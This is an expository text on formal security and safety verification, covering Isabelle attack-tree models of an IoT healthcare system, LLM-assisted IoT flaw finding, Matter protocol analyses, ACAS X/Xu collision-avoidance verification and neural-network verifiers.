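Attestation can confirm that one device holds the right software. But the device usually works with phones, cloud servers and people, and the combination can be insecure even if every part does what its maker intended. For example, a cloud server might correctly follow a rule that lets anyone read its files, while the hospital using it assumes that only doctors can. Engineers need a model of the whole system, including the people in it, to find such a fault.

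### Actors, locations and policies

Florian Kammüller's Isabelle infrastructure framework is a set of definitions and theorems for building such models. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2018) applies it to a system for monitoring people with Alzheimer's disease. Sensors in the home and a smartphone collect data, a cloud server stores it, and a hospital reads it.

The model is a graph with four locations: home, smartphone, cloud and hospital. It records which locations are connected, where each person is, what credentials they hold and what data each location contains. People, called actors, can get data, put data somewhere, process it, or move to another location. Each location has a local policy on who may do these things there. The smartphone requires a PIN, and the hospital requires a key and presence in the building. The home and the cloud allow anyone to do anything.

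A global policy states what the whole system should achieve, in this case that only the patient and the doctor can access the data in the cloud. Even if every location enforces its local policy perfectly, the system will still violate the global one, because the cloud's policy is too permissive.

A state is a snapshot of the whole graph, and each action leads from one state to another. The security question is whether any sequence of actions leads to a state that violates the global policy.

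### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and breaks it into smaller steps. Kammüller illustrates this with a textbook tree for opening a safe. Some branches are alternatives, such as cutting the safe open or learning its combination. Others must all succeed. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, for example, a thief has to get the owner to say it and be listening.

A tree drawn by hand can contain a step that is impossible in the real system. Kammüller therefore attaches two sets of states to every node, the states *I* in which the attack starts and the states *S* in which it has succeeded. He then defines when a tree is valid:

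- A single step is valid if, from every state in *I*, one action can lead to a state in *S*.
- An "and" node is valid if its steps are valid and each starts from the set of states in which the previous one ended.
- An "or" node is valid if its alternatives are valid, all of them end in *S*, and together they cover every state in *I*.

He proved in Isabelle that if a tree from *I* to *S* is valid, then

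**EF** *S*

holds in the model, which means that from every starting state some path eventually reaches *S*. A single step provides a path of length one. An "and" node joins paths end to end, and an "or" node supplies a path for each starting state from whichever alternative covers it.

Kammüller also proved the converse, that a valid attack tree exists if the set of starting states is finite and non-empty and every starting state can reach *S*. So for a system with a single starting state, proving that no valid tree exists also proves that the bad state is unreachable.

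In the health-care model, the attacker is an outsider called Eve. Let *I* contain the starting state, *C* the states in which she is accessing the cloud, and *B* the bad states. The attack tree has two steps:

```
GOAL: Eve can get the patient's data      from I to B
  AND
    Eve accesses the cloud                from I to C
    Eve can get the data stored there     from C to B
```

Each step takes one action, and the second starts where the first ends, so the tree is valid. The theorem then gives **EF** *B* without a separate search through the states. The tree demonstrates the method, but anyone reading the cloud's policy could see the problem without it. Kammüller defines a bad state as one in which the policy *permits* Eve to get the data, and that is already true at the start.

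### From an attack to a new design

Kammüller, in *Combining Secure System Design with Risk Assessment for IoT Healthcare Systems*, turns this analysis into a cycle. An engineer looks for an attack, changes the design to prevent it, and then analyses the new design. The health-care system went through four rounds, in which Bob is the patient:

| Design | Attack found | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Home, phone, cloud and hospital | Eve gets the data in the cloud | Label each item with its owner and permitted readers |
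| Labelled data | Eve processes the data and changes the label to her own | Allow only processing that leaves labels unchanged |
| Fixed labels | Eve learns Bob's data some other way and enters it as her own | Add a shared ledger in which each item has at most one label |
| Ledger | Eve impersonates the ledger's controller and overwrites Bob's entry | Have the participants agree on each entry |
| Ledger with agreement | "no attack known yet" | |

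Proofs alternated with the discovery of new attacks. For the design with fixed labels, Kammüller proved that processing never changes who owns an item, in any reachable state and at any location. The theorem was correct, but Eve could still enter a second copy under her own name. He discovered this attack when he failed to prove that all copies of an item have the same label. The ledger made that statement provable, but the model did not specify who controls the ledger, and this omission led to the next attack.

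The result in the last row is weaker than a proof that no attack exists. Kammüller also did not model how the participants reach agreement. He instead added a rule for its intended effect, that nobody can enter an item that already has an owner. This assumes that a real agreement protocol has that effect. In practice, each reading would also need its own identity. If an item were just the number 42, two patients with that reading could not both own theirs.

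The formal statements about the later attacks are also modest. For the second attack, the Isabelle proof shows only that Eve may process data in the cloud, and Kammüller explains in prose how Eve would use this to change a label.

### How added detail can undo security

Kammüller (2020), in *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle*, warns that a secure abstract design can have an insecure implementation, a problem known as the security refinement paradox. For example, an abstract design might treat client A and server B as single objects, with A sending B a secret message. Engineers then implement it with two computers connected by an encrypted channel. Nobody can read the message in transit, but another program on A's computer can read it before encryption.

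Kammüller's definition of refinement helps to explain why this does not contradict the purpose of refinement, which is to carry properties from a design to its implementation. The definition uses a function *E* that turns each detailed state into an abstract one by dropping the added detail. The detailed system is a refinement if, whenever it can get from a starting state *s*₀ to a state *s*, *E*(*s*₀) is a starting state of the abstract system and the abstract system can get from *E*(*s*₀) to *E*(*s*). So if the abstract system can never reach a certain state, the detailed system can never reach any state that *E* maps to it.

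In one detailed state, the message has arrived and no other program has read it. In another, it has arrived and a spying program on A's computer has a copy. The abstract design has no other programs, so *E* maps both states to "B has the message", which is what the design is supposed to achieve. The abstract proof is still true, but it cannot distinguish the safe outcome from the leak.

The remedy is to add the missing detail to the model and look for attacks again. This can help only with details that somebody has thought of. The WPA2 proof, for example, omitted key installation.

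The earlier health-care model was already in Isabelle, but Kammüller had described the refinement steps between its versions only informally. When he tried to prove them formally, he found and corrected subtle design errors that had made a secure refinement impossible.

Isabelle needs more human guidance than a model checker, but it can express statements about every function that preserves labels, which a model checker for finite systems cannot. *Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* (2023) lists other applications of the framework, including aircraft security, a coronavirus warning app and protocols between blockchains.

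### Models written by AI

Writing such a model by hand for every smart lock and camera would take too long. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) presents LL-Verifier, which uses language models to write the model and a model checker to search it for logic flaws. These flaws are mistakes in a system's rules, so they can remain even if the code follows the rules exactly.

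The input is a plain-English description of how users, devices and cloud servers interact, together with a security goal. The process has four steps:

1. An AI agent sorts the text into rules, possible events, the starting state, and the threats and goals.
2. A person checks the result, in particular that each rule includes an event and its consequences.
3. Other agents translate the text into a small formal language called Les, while a program checks their grammar and returns errors for repair.
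4. A compiler turns the result into input for the model checker Maude, which tries every sequence of events that the model allows.

A typical rule is that if a device has no owner and a user presents the right key, the cloud records that user as the owner. The model must also describe what an attacker can do. Trusted parties always follow their rules, while untrusted ones may act in any order or not at all, but can use only information they have. Les builds in this distinction and a fixed format for parties and events. When the researchers asked an AI to write Maude directly for three products, its models covered only 27 of 44 rules and some failed to run, while the models in Les covered all 44.

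One security goal is that a distant attacker must not be able to end somebody's ownership of a device. The researchers describe the violation in temporal logic, with **X** again meaning "at the next step" and **F** meaning "at some point":

**F** [ *remote* ∧ *owner* ∧ **X**(*remote* ∧ ¬*owner*) ]

Here *remote* means that the attacker is away from the device, and *owner* means that the victim owns it. This formula alone would also match an owner who resets her device while the attacker is elsewhere. The researchers therefore require that the victim take no further action once she owns the device.

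#### Flaws and false alarms

Fang and colleagues found 35 flaws across 27 devices. Thirty were new and affected products from 23 vendors, and the researchers confirmed all 30 on real devices. Fourteen vendors and the organisation behind the Matter standard acknowledged the flaws and were preparing fixes.

In many of the flaws, one part of a system allowed access that another part denied. In products from eight vendors, the cloud and the device each followed their own rules correctly. But after an owner removed a guest, the guest could no longer use the device through the cloud, while the device itself still accepted the guest's commands.

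To measure how well AI writes models, the researchers used descriptions of 29 protocols, averaging 425 words and 12 rules. The AI captured 96.8% of the rules but only 64.3% of the security properties. For 19 of the 29 protocols, its model revealed the flaw without human help. Two models each raised a false alarm and missed the real flaw. Fang and colleagues state that their analysis produces no false positives within the chosen threat model, but this holds only if the protocol model is correct.

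The benchmark included 24 of the protocols because the project had found new flaws in them, so the figure of 19 may overstate how well the AI performs. The other five had flaws known from earlier studies, and the AI's unaided models revealed none of those. Repairing a failed model took 2.3 manual corrections on average. The researchers compared AI systems from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may need less help.

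### A guarantee or a list of faults

| | Isabelle infrastructure framework | LL-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the model | A researcher | AI, from text that a person has checked |
| How people check the model | Failed proofs and newly found attacks expose omissions | They compare it with reference models and try the attacks on real devices |
| Result | Theorems about a design, and attacks on it | A list of confirmed flaws |

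Errors in a model matter less when the aim is to find faults. If LL-Verifier's model includes something that the real device cannot do, the researchers will find out when they try the attack on the device and it fails. Kammüller's theorem would remain valid even if his model omitted something that the real system can do, and there would be no attack to test that might reveal the omission. A theorem therefore needs stronger evidence that its model is accurate, and his papers argue for the health-care model mainly by refining it.

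LL-Verifier can also miss flaws if the description or the AI's translation omits a rule, so finding none does not prove that the product is secure.

### The Matter smart-home standard

Matter is a standard that lets smart-home products from different companies work together. Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung support it, and by July 2025 there were 8,696 certified products. A new device first pairs with a controller, such as a smart speaker, using an eight-digit passcode, usually printed as a QR code. It then receives a certificate, which it uses to set up later connections.

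Duttagupta, Kolozyan and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Matter?*, analysed both procedures in ProVerif, a tool previously applied to Signal's handshake. They proved that pairing confirms that the controller knows the passcode, keeps the resulting keys secret, and does not expose earlier messages if the passcode later leaks. The certificate procedure also met its goals of secrecy and mutual authentication.

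They found a weakness in a shortcut for resuming an earlier connection. An attacker could break a resumed connection with only a temporary key from one of the two parties, while breaking a normal connection would also require a secret shared by the devices in the home network.

These are symbolic proofs, so they do not account for how easily an attacker could guess a passcode. Matter lets devices protect the passcode with as few as 1,000 rounds of a deliberately slow calculation, whereas current advice is 600,000. At the lower setting, Duttagupta and colleagues needed 0.36 milliseconds per passcode on a laptop. An attacker who had obtained a value derived from the passcode could therefore test all 100 million possibilities in about

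0.00036 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 36,000 seconds,

or ten hours. With 600,000 rounds it would take about eight months. The researchers also tested a certified software library for Matter and found that it did not enforce the limit of 20 failed pairing attempts. Its developers fixed this.

The analysis assumed that attackers could not tamper with a device or extract its keys. In a rented or shared home, many people have the opportunity to do either. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, describe seven flaws, three in Matter's design and four in its implementation, that someone with brief physical access could exploit. By copying credentials from a device or controller, an intruder could impersonate it and continue to watch and control the home after leaving. They confirmed this on commercial products.

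Secrecy and authentication also do not guarantee that a device stays available. *MaDoS* (Zohdi and Antonioli, 2026) describes attacks that use Matter's status messages to deny service.

Other flaws arise when a company adds Matter to a product that already has its own app. LL-Verifier found that in one such product, a guest with limited rights in the app could also connect through Matter. The device stored the Matter permission separately, so removing the guest in the app did not cancel it. Xing's *Hidden and Lost Control* reports a wider class of design flaws in the Matter controls that vendors offer to users. A proof about Matter's pairing procedure would not reveal these flaws, because they depend on a second access system outside the standard.

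The standard's developers have since addressed one gap, that a device could not verify who made the controller connecting to it. According to Kolbow-Lehradt's *Matter update*, version 1.4.2 lets manufacturers add a cryptographic check that a controller really is, for example, an Apple HomePod or an Amazon Echo.

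## Aircraft collision avoidance, from tables to neural networks

Aircraft move continuously, so a proof that two of them will not collide has to include equations of motion, whereas a model of a smart lock can treat each event as a single step. Every large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its design dates from the late 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started work on a successor, ACAS X, to cope with more crowded skies and with drones.

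TCAS follows geometric rules, whereas ACAS X uses a large table of scores. Its developers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. A computer then worked out which advice would make a collision least likely and, as a lower priority, disturb pilots least. In flight, the software looks up the current situation, interpolates between neighbouring entries and gives the pilot the advisory with the best score. This might be "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", "do not descend" or, if there is no danger, "clear of conflict".

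In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) analysed this table for the FAA while ACAS X was still in development. They counted an encounter as a collision if the other aircraft, the intruder, came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft carrying ACAS X, the ownship. No advice can prevent every collision, because two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close to avoid each other. The researchers therefore worked out when each advisory is safe, then checked whether the table chose a safe one wherever one existed.

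### When an advisory is safe

In the model, the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the ownship does not turn. For most advisories, the pilot starts to comply within five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more. Under these assumptions, only the horizontal distance and the height difference between the two aircraft matter.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach each other at 800 feet per second (the numbers here are invented). The ownship's pilot reacts at once to "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which is 25 feet per second. At a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, reaching that rate takes about three seconds. From then on, the height gained *t* seconds after the advisory is

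25*t* − 39 feet.

The ownship needs to gain 100 feet before the intruder comes within 500 feet. Gaining 100 feet takes 5.56 seconds, and in that time the gap closes by about 4,450 feet. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts more than about 4,950 feet away.

Jeannin and colleagues derived a general formula for such safe regions, for any heights, speeds and advisories, and wrote it in two forms. The first requires that, at every future moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet clear of the path that a minimally compliant pilot would fly. This form is convenient for proofs, but a computer cannot check every future moment. The second describes the region's boundaries with ordinary arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. The researchers proved that the two forms are equivalent using KeYmaera, a proof tool for systems that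 mix software and continuous motion.

### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic extends Hoare's contracts to programs that contain equations of motion. The formula

*p* → [α] *q*

means that if *p* holds at the start, *q* holds after every possible run of the program α. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the ACAS X theorem in a compact form, where *L* is the condition that the current advisory is safe:

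(*init* ∧ *L*) → [ ( (*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion* )\* ] *nocol*

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *init* ∧ *L* | Some simple facts about the constants hold, and the first advisory is safe |
| *advisory*; ?*L* | Choose any new advisory, but continue only if it is safe in the present situation |
| ∪ *skip* | Or keep the old advisory |
| *acc* | The pilot chooses an acceleration |
| *motion* | Both aircraft fly on for any length of time |
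| \* | Repeat all this any number of times |
| *nocol* | The aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically |

The *motion* part is

*r*′ = −*r*<sub>v</sub>, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*  &  (*wv* ≥ *wv*<sub>f</sub> ∨ *wa* ≥ *a*<sub>r</sub>).

A prime marks a rate of change. The horizontal distance *r* shrinks at the closing speed *r*<sub>v</sub>. The intruder's relative height *h* falls at the rate *v*, which is the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. The rate of change of *v* is the acceleration *a*. The condition after "&" means that the pilot complies. For an instruction to climb, *w* is 1, and the ownship must either have reached the required rate *v*<sub>f</sub> or be accelerating towards it at *a*<sub>r</sub> or more. For an instruction to descend, *w* is −1, which reverses both inequalities.

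Like the pump's proof, this one rests on an invariant, which is that the current advisory is safe. If following an advisory from now on cannot cause a collision, the same is true a second later for a pilot who has been following it. Any new advisory must pass the test ?*L* before it replaces the old one. The theorem does not depend on how the software picks its advisories, so it applies to any version of the table.

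### Unsafe entries in the table

The ACAS X table covers combinations of distance, direction, speed, height and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues compared it with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points of its grid, leaving out only one recently added advisory.

| Pilot's reaction | Table's advisory safe, or no safe advisory available | Table's advisory unsafe although a safe one existed |
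|---|---|---|
| After three seconds | 97.7% | 2.3% (15.2 billion points) |
| Immediate | 97.6% | 2.4% (15.6 billion points) |

The 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory would have helped, so it is not a safety rating. The grid gives rare situations as much weight as common ones, so the 2.3% does not mean that the advice is wrong in 2.3% of real encounters.

In one of the unsafe cases, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without advice, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds and be more than 700 feet apart vertically by the time they came within 500 feet horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends to within 67 feet of the ownship's height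 as the aircraft meet. The developers traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began to improve them.

Many of the 15 billion cases may be false alarms. The comparison assumes that the pilot follows each advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a better one a second later. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes to its scores in flight, for example when the ground is close. A longer paper by Jeannin, Ghorbal and Kouskoulas takes later advisories into account. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption of a predictable intruder and models the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions.

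The comparison could also miss dangers between grid points. Suppose the lowest score wins, and advisory A scores 0 at one point and 10 at the next, B scores 10 and 0, and C scores 4 at both. A wins at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them, interpolation gives A and B a score of 5 each and C a score of 4, so C wins. Checking only the winners at the two grid points would not show whether C was safe.

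### From a proof to a runtime monitor

The theorem can also be used without correcting billions of table entries. It requires only that every new advisory pass the test ?*L*, which an onboard computer can run during the flight. A runtime monitor is a simple checked program that watches a running system and takes over or stops it when a condition is broken. For ACAS X, the monitor would evaluate the safe-region formula for each advisory from the table and substitute a safe advisory if the table's choice failed. The table could then contain any number of errors without invalidating the guarantee. While the encounter stays within the model, the monitor can always keep the old advisory, which is still safe.

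ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives monitors from models in differential dynamic logic and proves them correct. The monitors can also check whether the real world still matches the model. For example, the ACAS X model assumes a constant closing speed. If two measurements a second apart show different closing speeds, no run of the model could have produced them. The monitor can then report that the theorem no longer applies, but it cannot restore the guarantee for an intruder that has started to turn.

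Jeannin and colleagues discussed the monitor with the ACAS X developers, along with the options of penalising unsafe advisories when computing the table or when adjusting its scores in flight. They considered the monitor the cleanest of the three in theory, but it would add another decision-making component to the aircraft.

### ACAS Xu: 45 networks instead of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict". Its table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, and the networks fit into less than 3 megabytes.

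A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results, and applies the function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It produces a score for each of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

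Engineers cannot check a network entry by entry as they can a table, and 13,000 weights do not form rules that a person could read. They can instead verify individual properties. One is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Let *H* be the set of such inputs, defined by ranges for the distance, angles and speeds, and write COC for the score of "clear of conflict" and WL, WR, SL and SR for the scores of the weak and strong turns. The property is

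for every *x* in *H*:  min( WL(*x*), WR(*x*), SL(*x*), SR(*x*) ) < COC(*x*).

As with the pump's dose check, a solver looks for a counterexample, here an input in *H* that breaks the inequality.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, were the first to verify such properties for networks of this size. Earlier specialised tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. They tested ten properties:

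| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 out of time |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved |
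| Advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 out of time |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The specification in the second row turned out to be too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the researchers learned that this was acceptable even when the intruder was distant. The single violation in the last row was a real fault. After a "weak left" advisory, with a large vertical separation, the network should have continued with "weak left" or advised "clear of conflict", but for some input it did neither. The lookup table gave different advice from the network for that input, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

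### How the verifiers work

A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive, and it then passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and standard methods for linear inequalities can determine exactly whether a property holds for that combination of states. But 300 neurons have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, so trying them all is impossible.

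Reluplex avoids most of this splitting. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repeatedly repairs these inconsistencies. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after five failed repairs of that neuron. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the states of all the rest.

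Newer verifiers rely more on bounds. They calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer, without deciding which state it is in. This is fast, but the ranges can be too wide to prove the property. Consider an invented network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

*a* = max(0, *x*)
*b* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
*y* = *a* − *b*

The property to prove is *y* ≤ 0.6.

Simple ranges fail because they treat the neurons separately, even though the neurons share an input. Since *x* is at most 1, both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the ranges allow *y* to be as large as 1 − 0 = 1. That would require *a* to be 1 and *b* to be 0, which is impossible because *a* is 1 only when *x* is 1, and then *b* is 1 too.

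Linear bounds keep *x* in the calculation. Over the whole range, *a* is never above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and *b* is never below (2*x* − 1)/4. Therefore

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − (2*x* − 1)/4 = 0.75.

That is closer but still too high, and no other choice of straight lines for the two neurons does better. The verifier now splits on the state of *a*:

- If *x* ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive and *y* = 0.
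- If *x* ≥ 0, *a* is exactly *x*. The verifier can now use the line *b* ≥ (2*x* − 1)/2, which gives *y* ≤ *x* − (2*x* − 1)/2 = 0.5.

In both cases *y* is at most 0.5, so the property holds. This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier calculates bounds, splits only where they are inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. Splitting could not have proved *y* ≤ 0.4, because *x* = 0.5 gives *y* = 0.5. Many verifiers therefore begin with a quick search for a counterexample.

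Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But any formula in 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with true-or-false variables, can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. For instance, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three variables is true, and 0 if none is. A verifier whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size on every network could therefore solve every problem in the class NP in such a time. Nobody knows whether this is possible. As with SAT solving, the result concerns only the hardest cases.

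### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, where each instance is one network with one property and a time limit. It proved the property in 1,982 instances and found a counterexample in 1,182.

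Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The properties hold in 139 instances and fail in 47. Most of the proofs that took Reluplex minutes or hours now take a few seconds.

| Networks | Parameters each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
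| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all of them counterexamples |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the property and the network's operations as well as its size. If a property allows only a tiny change to the input, most neurons stay in one state, so even a huge network needs few splits. Some VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they use multiplication and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their developers had also removed the easy instances from the test. Even VGGNet16 is small next to current language models, and the transformers in the competition had only two or three layers.

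Most of the image properties are also modest. They require only that the classification stay the same when each pixel changes slightly, so a network can satisfy them even if the original classification is wrong. For a network that processes camera images, even describing the relevant inputs is difficult.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main track.

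### Collisions despite proved properties

The head-on property requires the network to command a turn, but it does not specify which turn or prevent the next command from undoing it. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of commands and on how the ownship moves in response. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks together with the aircraft's motion.

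They made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every order immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Then they worked backwards from every possible collision:

1. They divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
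3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each rounded state, and kept only the states for which the networks would have ordered the turn that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

A chain that reaches ten nautical miles is an encounter in which the system had ample opportunity to prevent the collision but failed to. The search found such chains within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

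In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks command a turn back into it. In another case, lasting 159 seconds, the command switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the numerical value of the angle to it jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

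Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the relative height was changing, they found about one collision in every 14 batches. Across 300 million simulations in total, the fastest ownship in a collision was flying at no more than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

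These networks were an early prototype, and a system that causes some collisions can still prevent many more. The developers judged collision avoidance by its overall effect on risk, and Bak and Tran do not dispute that the system could reduce that risk. But a lower average risk can hide encounters in which the aircraft would have been safer without advice.

Bak and Tran also proved, in 32 minutes, that under their assumptions the system never causes or permits a collision when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Their analysis checked for collisions once a second, and the proof applies only if the software rounds its inputs as the analysis did. A manufacturer could add this rounding to the aircraft, usually with a small loss in performance. The networks would then behave like a large table again, and engineers could verify them by running them on every combination of rounded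 inputs.

Katz and colleagues suggested combining proofs about the networks with the safe regions for ACAS X to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. The existing regions cannot be used for this because they assume that neither aircraft turns.

### Rounding errors and faults in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the network itself. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use,

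(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives the correct answer, 1. Two computers that add a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. A property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on the aircraft if the margin is small enough.

Verifiers are also subject to rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because calculating with exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and restarted part of the calculation if it grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these precautions do not guarantee a correct result.

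The competition's organisers have changed how they treat counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding matters. In earlier years they accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, an input must satisfy its limits exactly, and a counterexample whose output is off by up to 0.0001 no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that some borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

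Ordinary programming mistakes are a larger problem. In 2026, the organisers rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 rejected answers. Its developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, which are false alarms. NeuralSAT had 94 rejected answers, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. The published totals do not separate false alarms from false proofs, although only a false proof could lead someone to trust an unsafe network.

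False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. This is weak evidence that ACT is better at the task, because the benchmark's developers had removed most instances with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal tools that give false proofs. ACT also had ten answers rejected on other benchmarks.

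Two benchmarks test the verifiers more directly. One consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known in advance. The other contains properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual quick searches are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT had eight answers rejected on the second benchmark, and α,β-CROWN had one, its only rejected answer.

### Proofs that another program can check

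When a verifier finds a violation, it can supply the input that causes it, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that input, but a verifier that reports success usually supplies no comparable evidence. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed that verifiers support a report of success with a proof that a separate program can check, and several groups have since built verifiers that do this.

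For the two-neuron network, such a proof could consist of the split at *x* = 0 and the line *b* ≥ (2*x* − 1)/2 for the second case. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover every input, that *b* is never below the line, and that *y* is at most 0.5 in both cases. As with a proof assistant's kernel, a fault in the search could not make the checker accept a false result. The checker could also use exact fractions, because checking a finished proof takes far fewer steps than finding it. The proof for a large network has to cover every branch of the search, so it can become very long.

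VNN-COMP's organisers hope to eventually require such proofs for every property that a tool reports as true. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can account for rounding errors directly on an ordinary processor, but its developers do not claim this for its faster calculations on graphics processors.

Neither remedy would have prevented the collisions that Bak and Tran found. The ownship that turned back into the intruder's path was following a sequence of outputs, and even a perfectly checked proof of the head-on property would cover only a single output of a single network.

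## A camera-guided aircraft on the taxiway

Boeing has built an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to turn left, turn right or go straight. The aircraft moves, and the loop repeats with a new image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

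The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers could write "the intruder is directly ahead" as ranges of numbers. A TaxiNet image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. The obvious specification would be:

for every image taken *d* metres from the centre line, the estimate is within 1 metre of *d*.

Nobody can express this in logic, because no known formula separates images taken from that position from all other combinations of 216,000 numbers. The formula would have to allow for rain, skid marks, low sun and a dirty lens.

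Verifiers can instead prove robustness around a particular image *x*. Writing *f* for the estimated distance, the property is

if no pixel of *x*′ differs from *x* by more than ε, then |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ.

As with the image classifiers in the verification competition, such a proof does not show that the original estimate *f*(*x*) is right. It also would not cover the same view an hour later, when a shadow has moved and greatly changed thousands of pixels.

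### A table in place of the camera and the network

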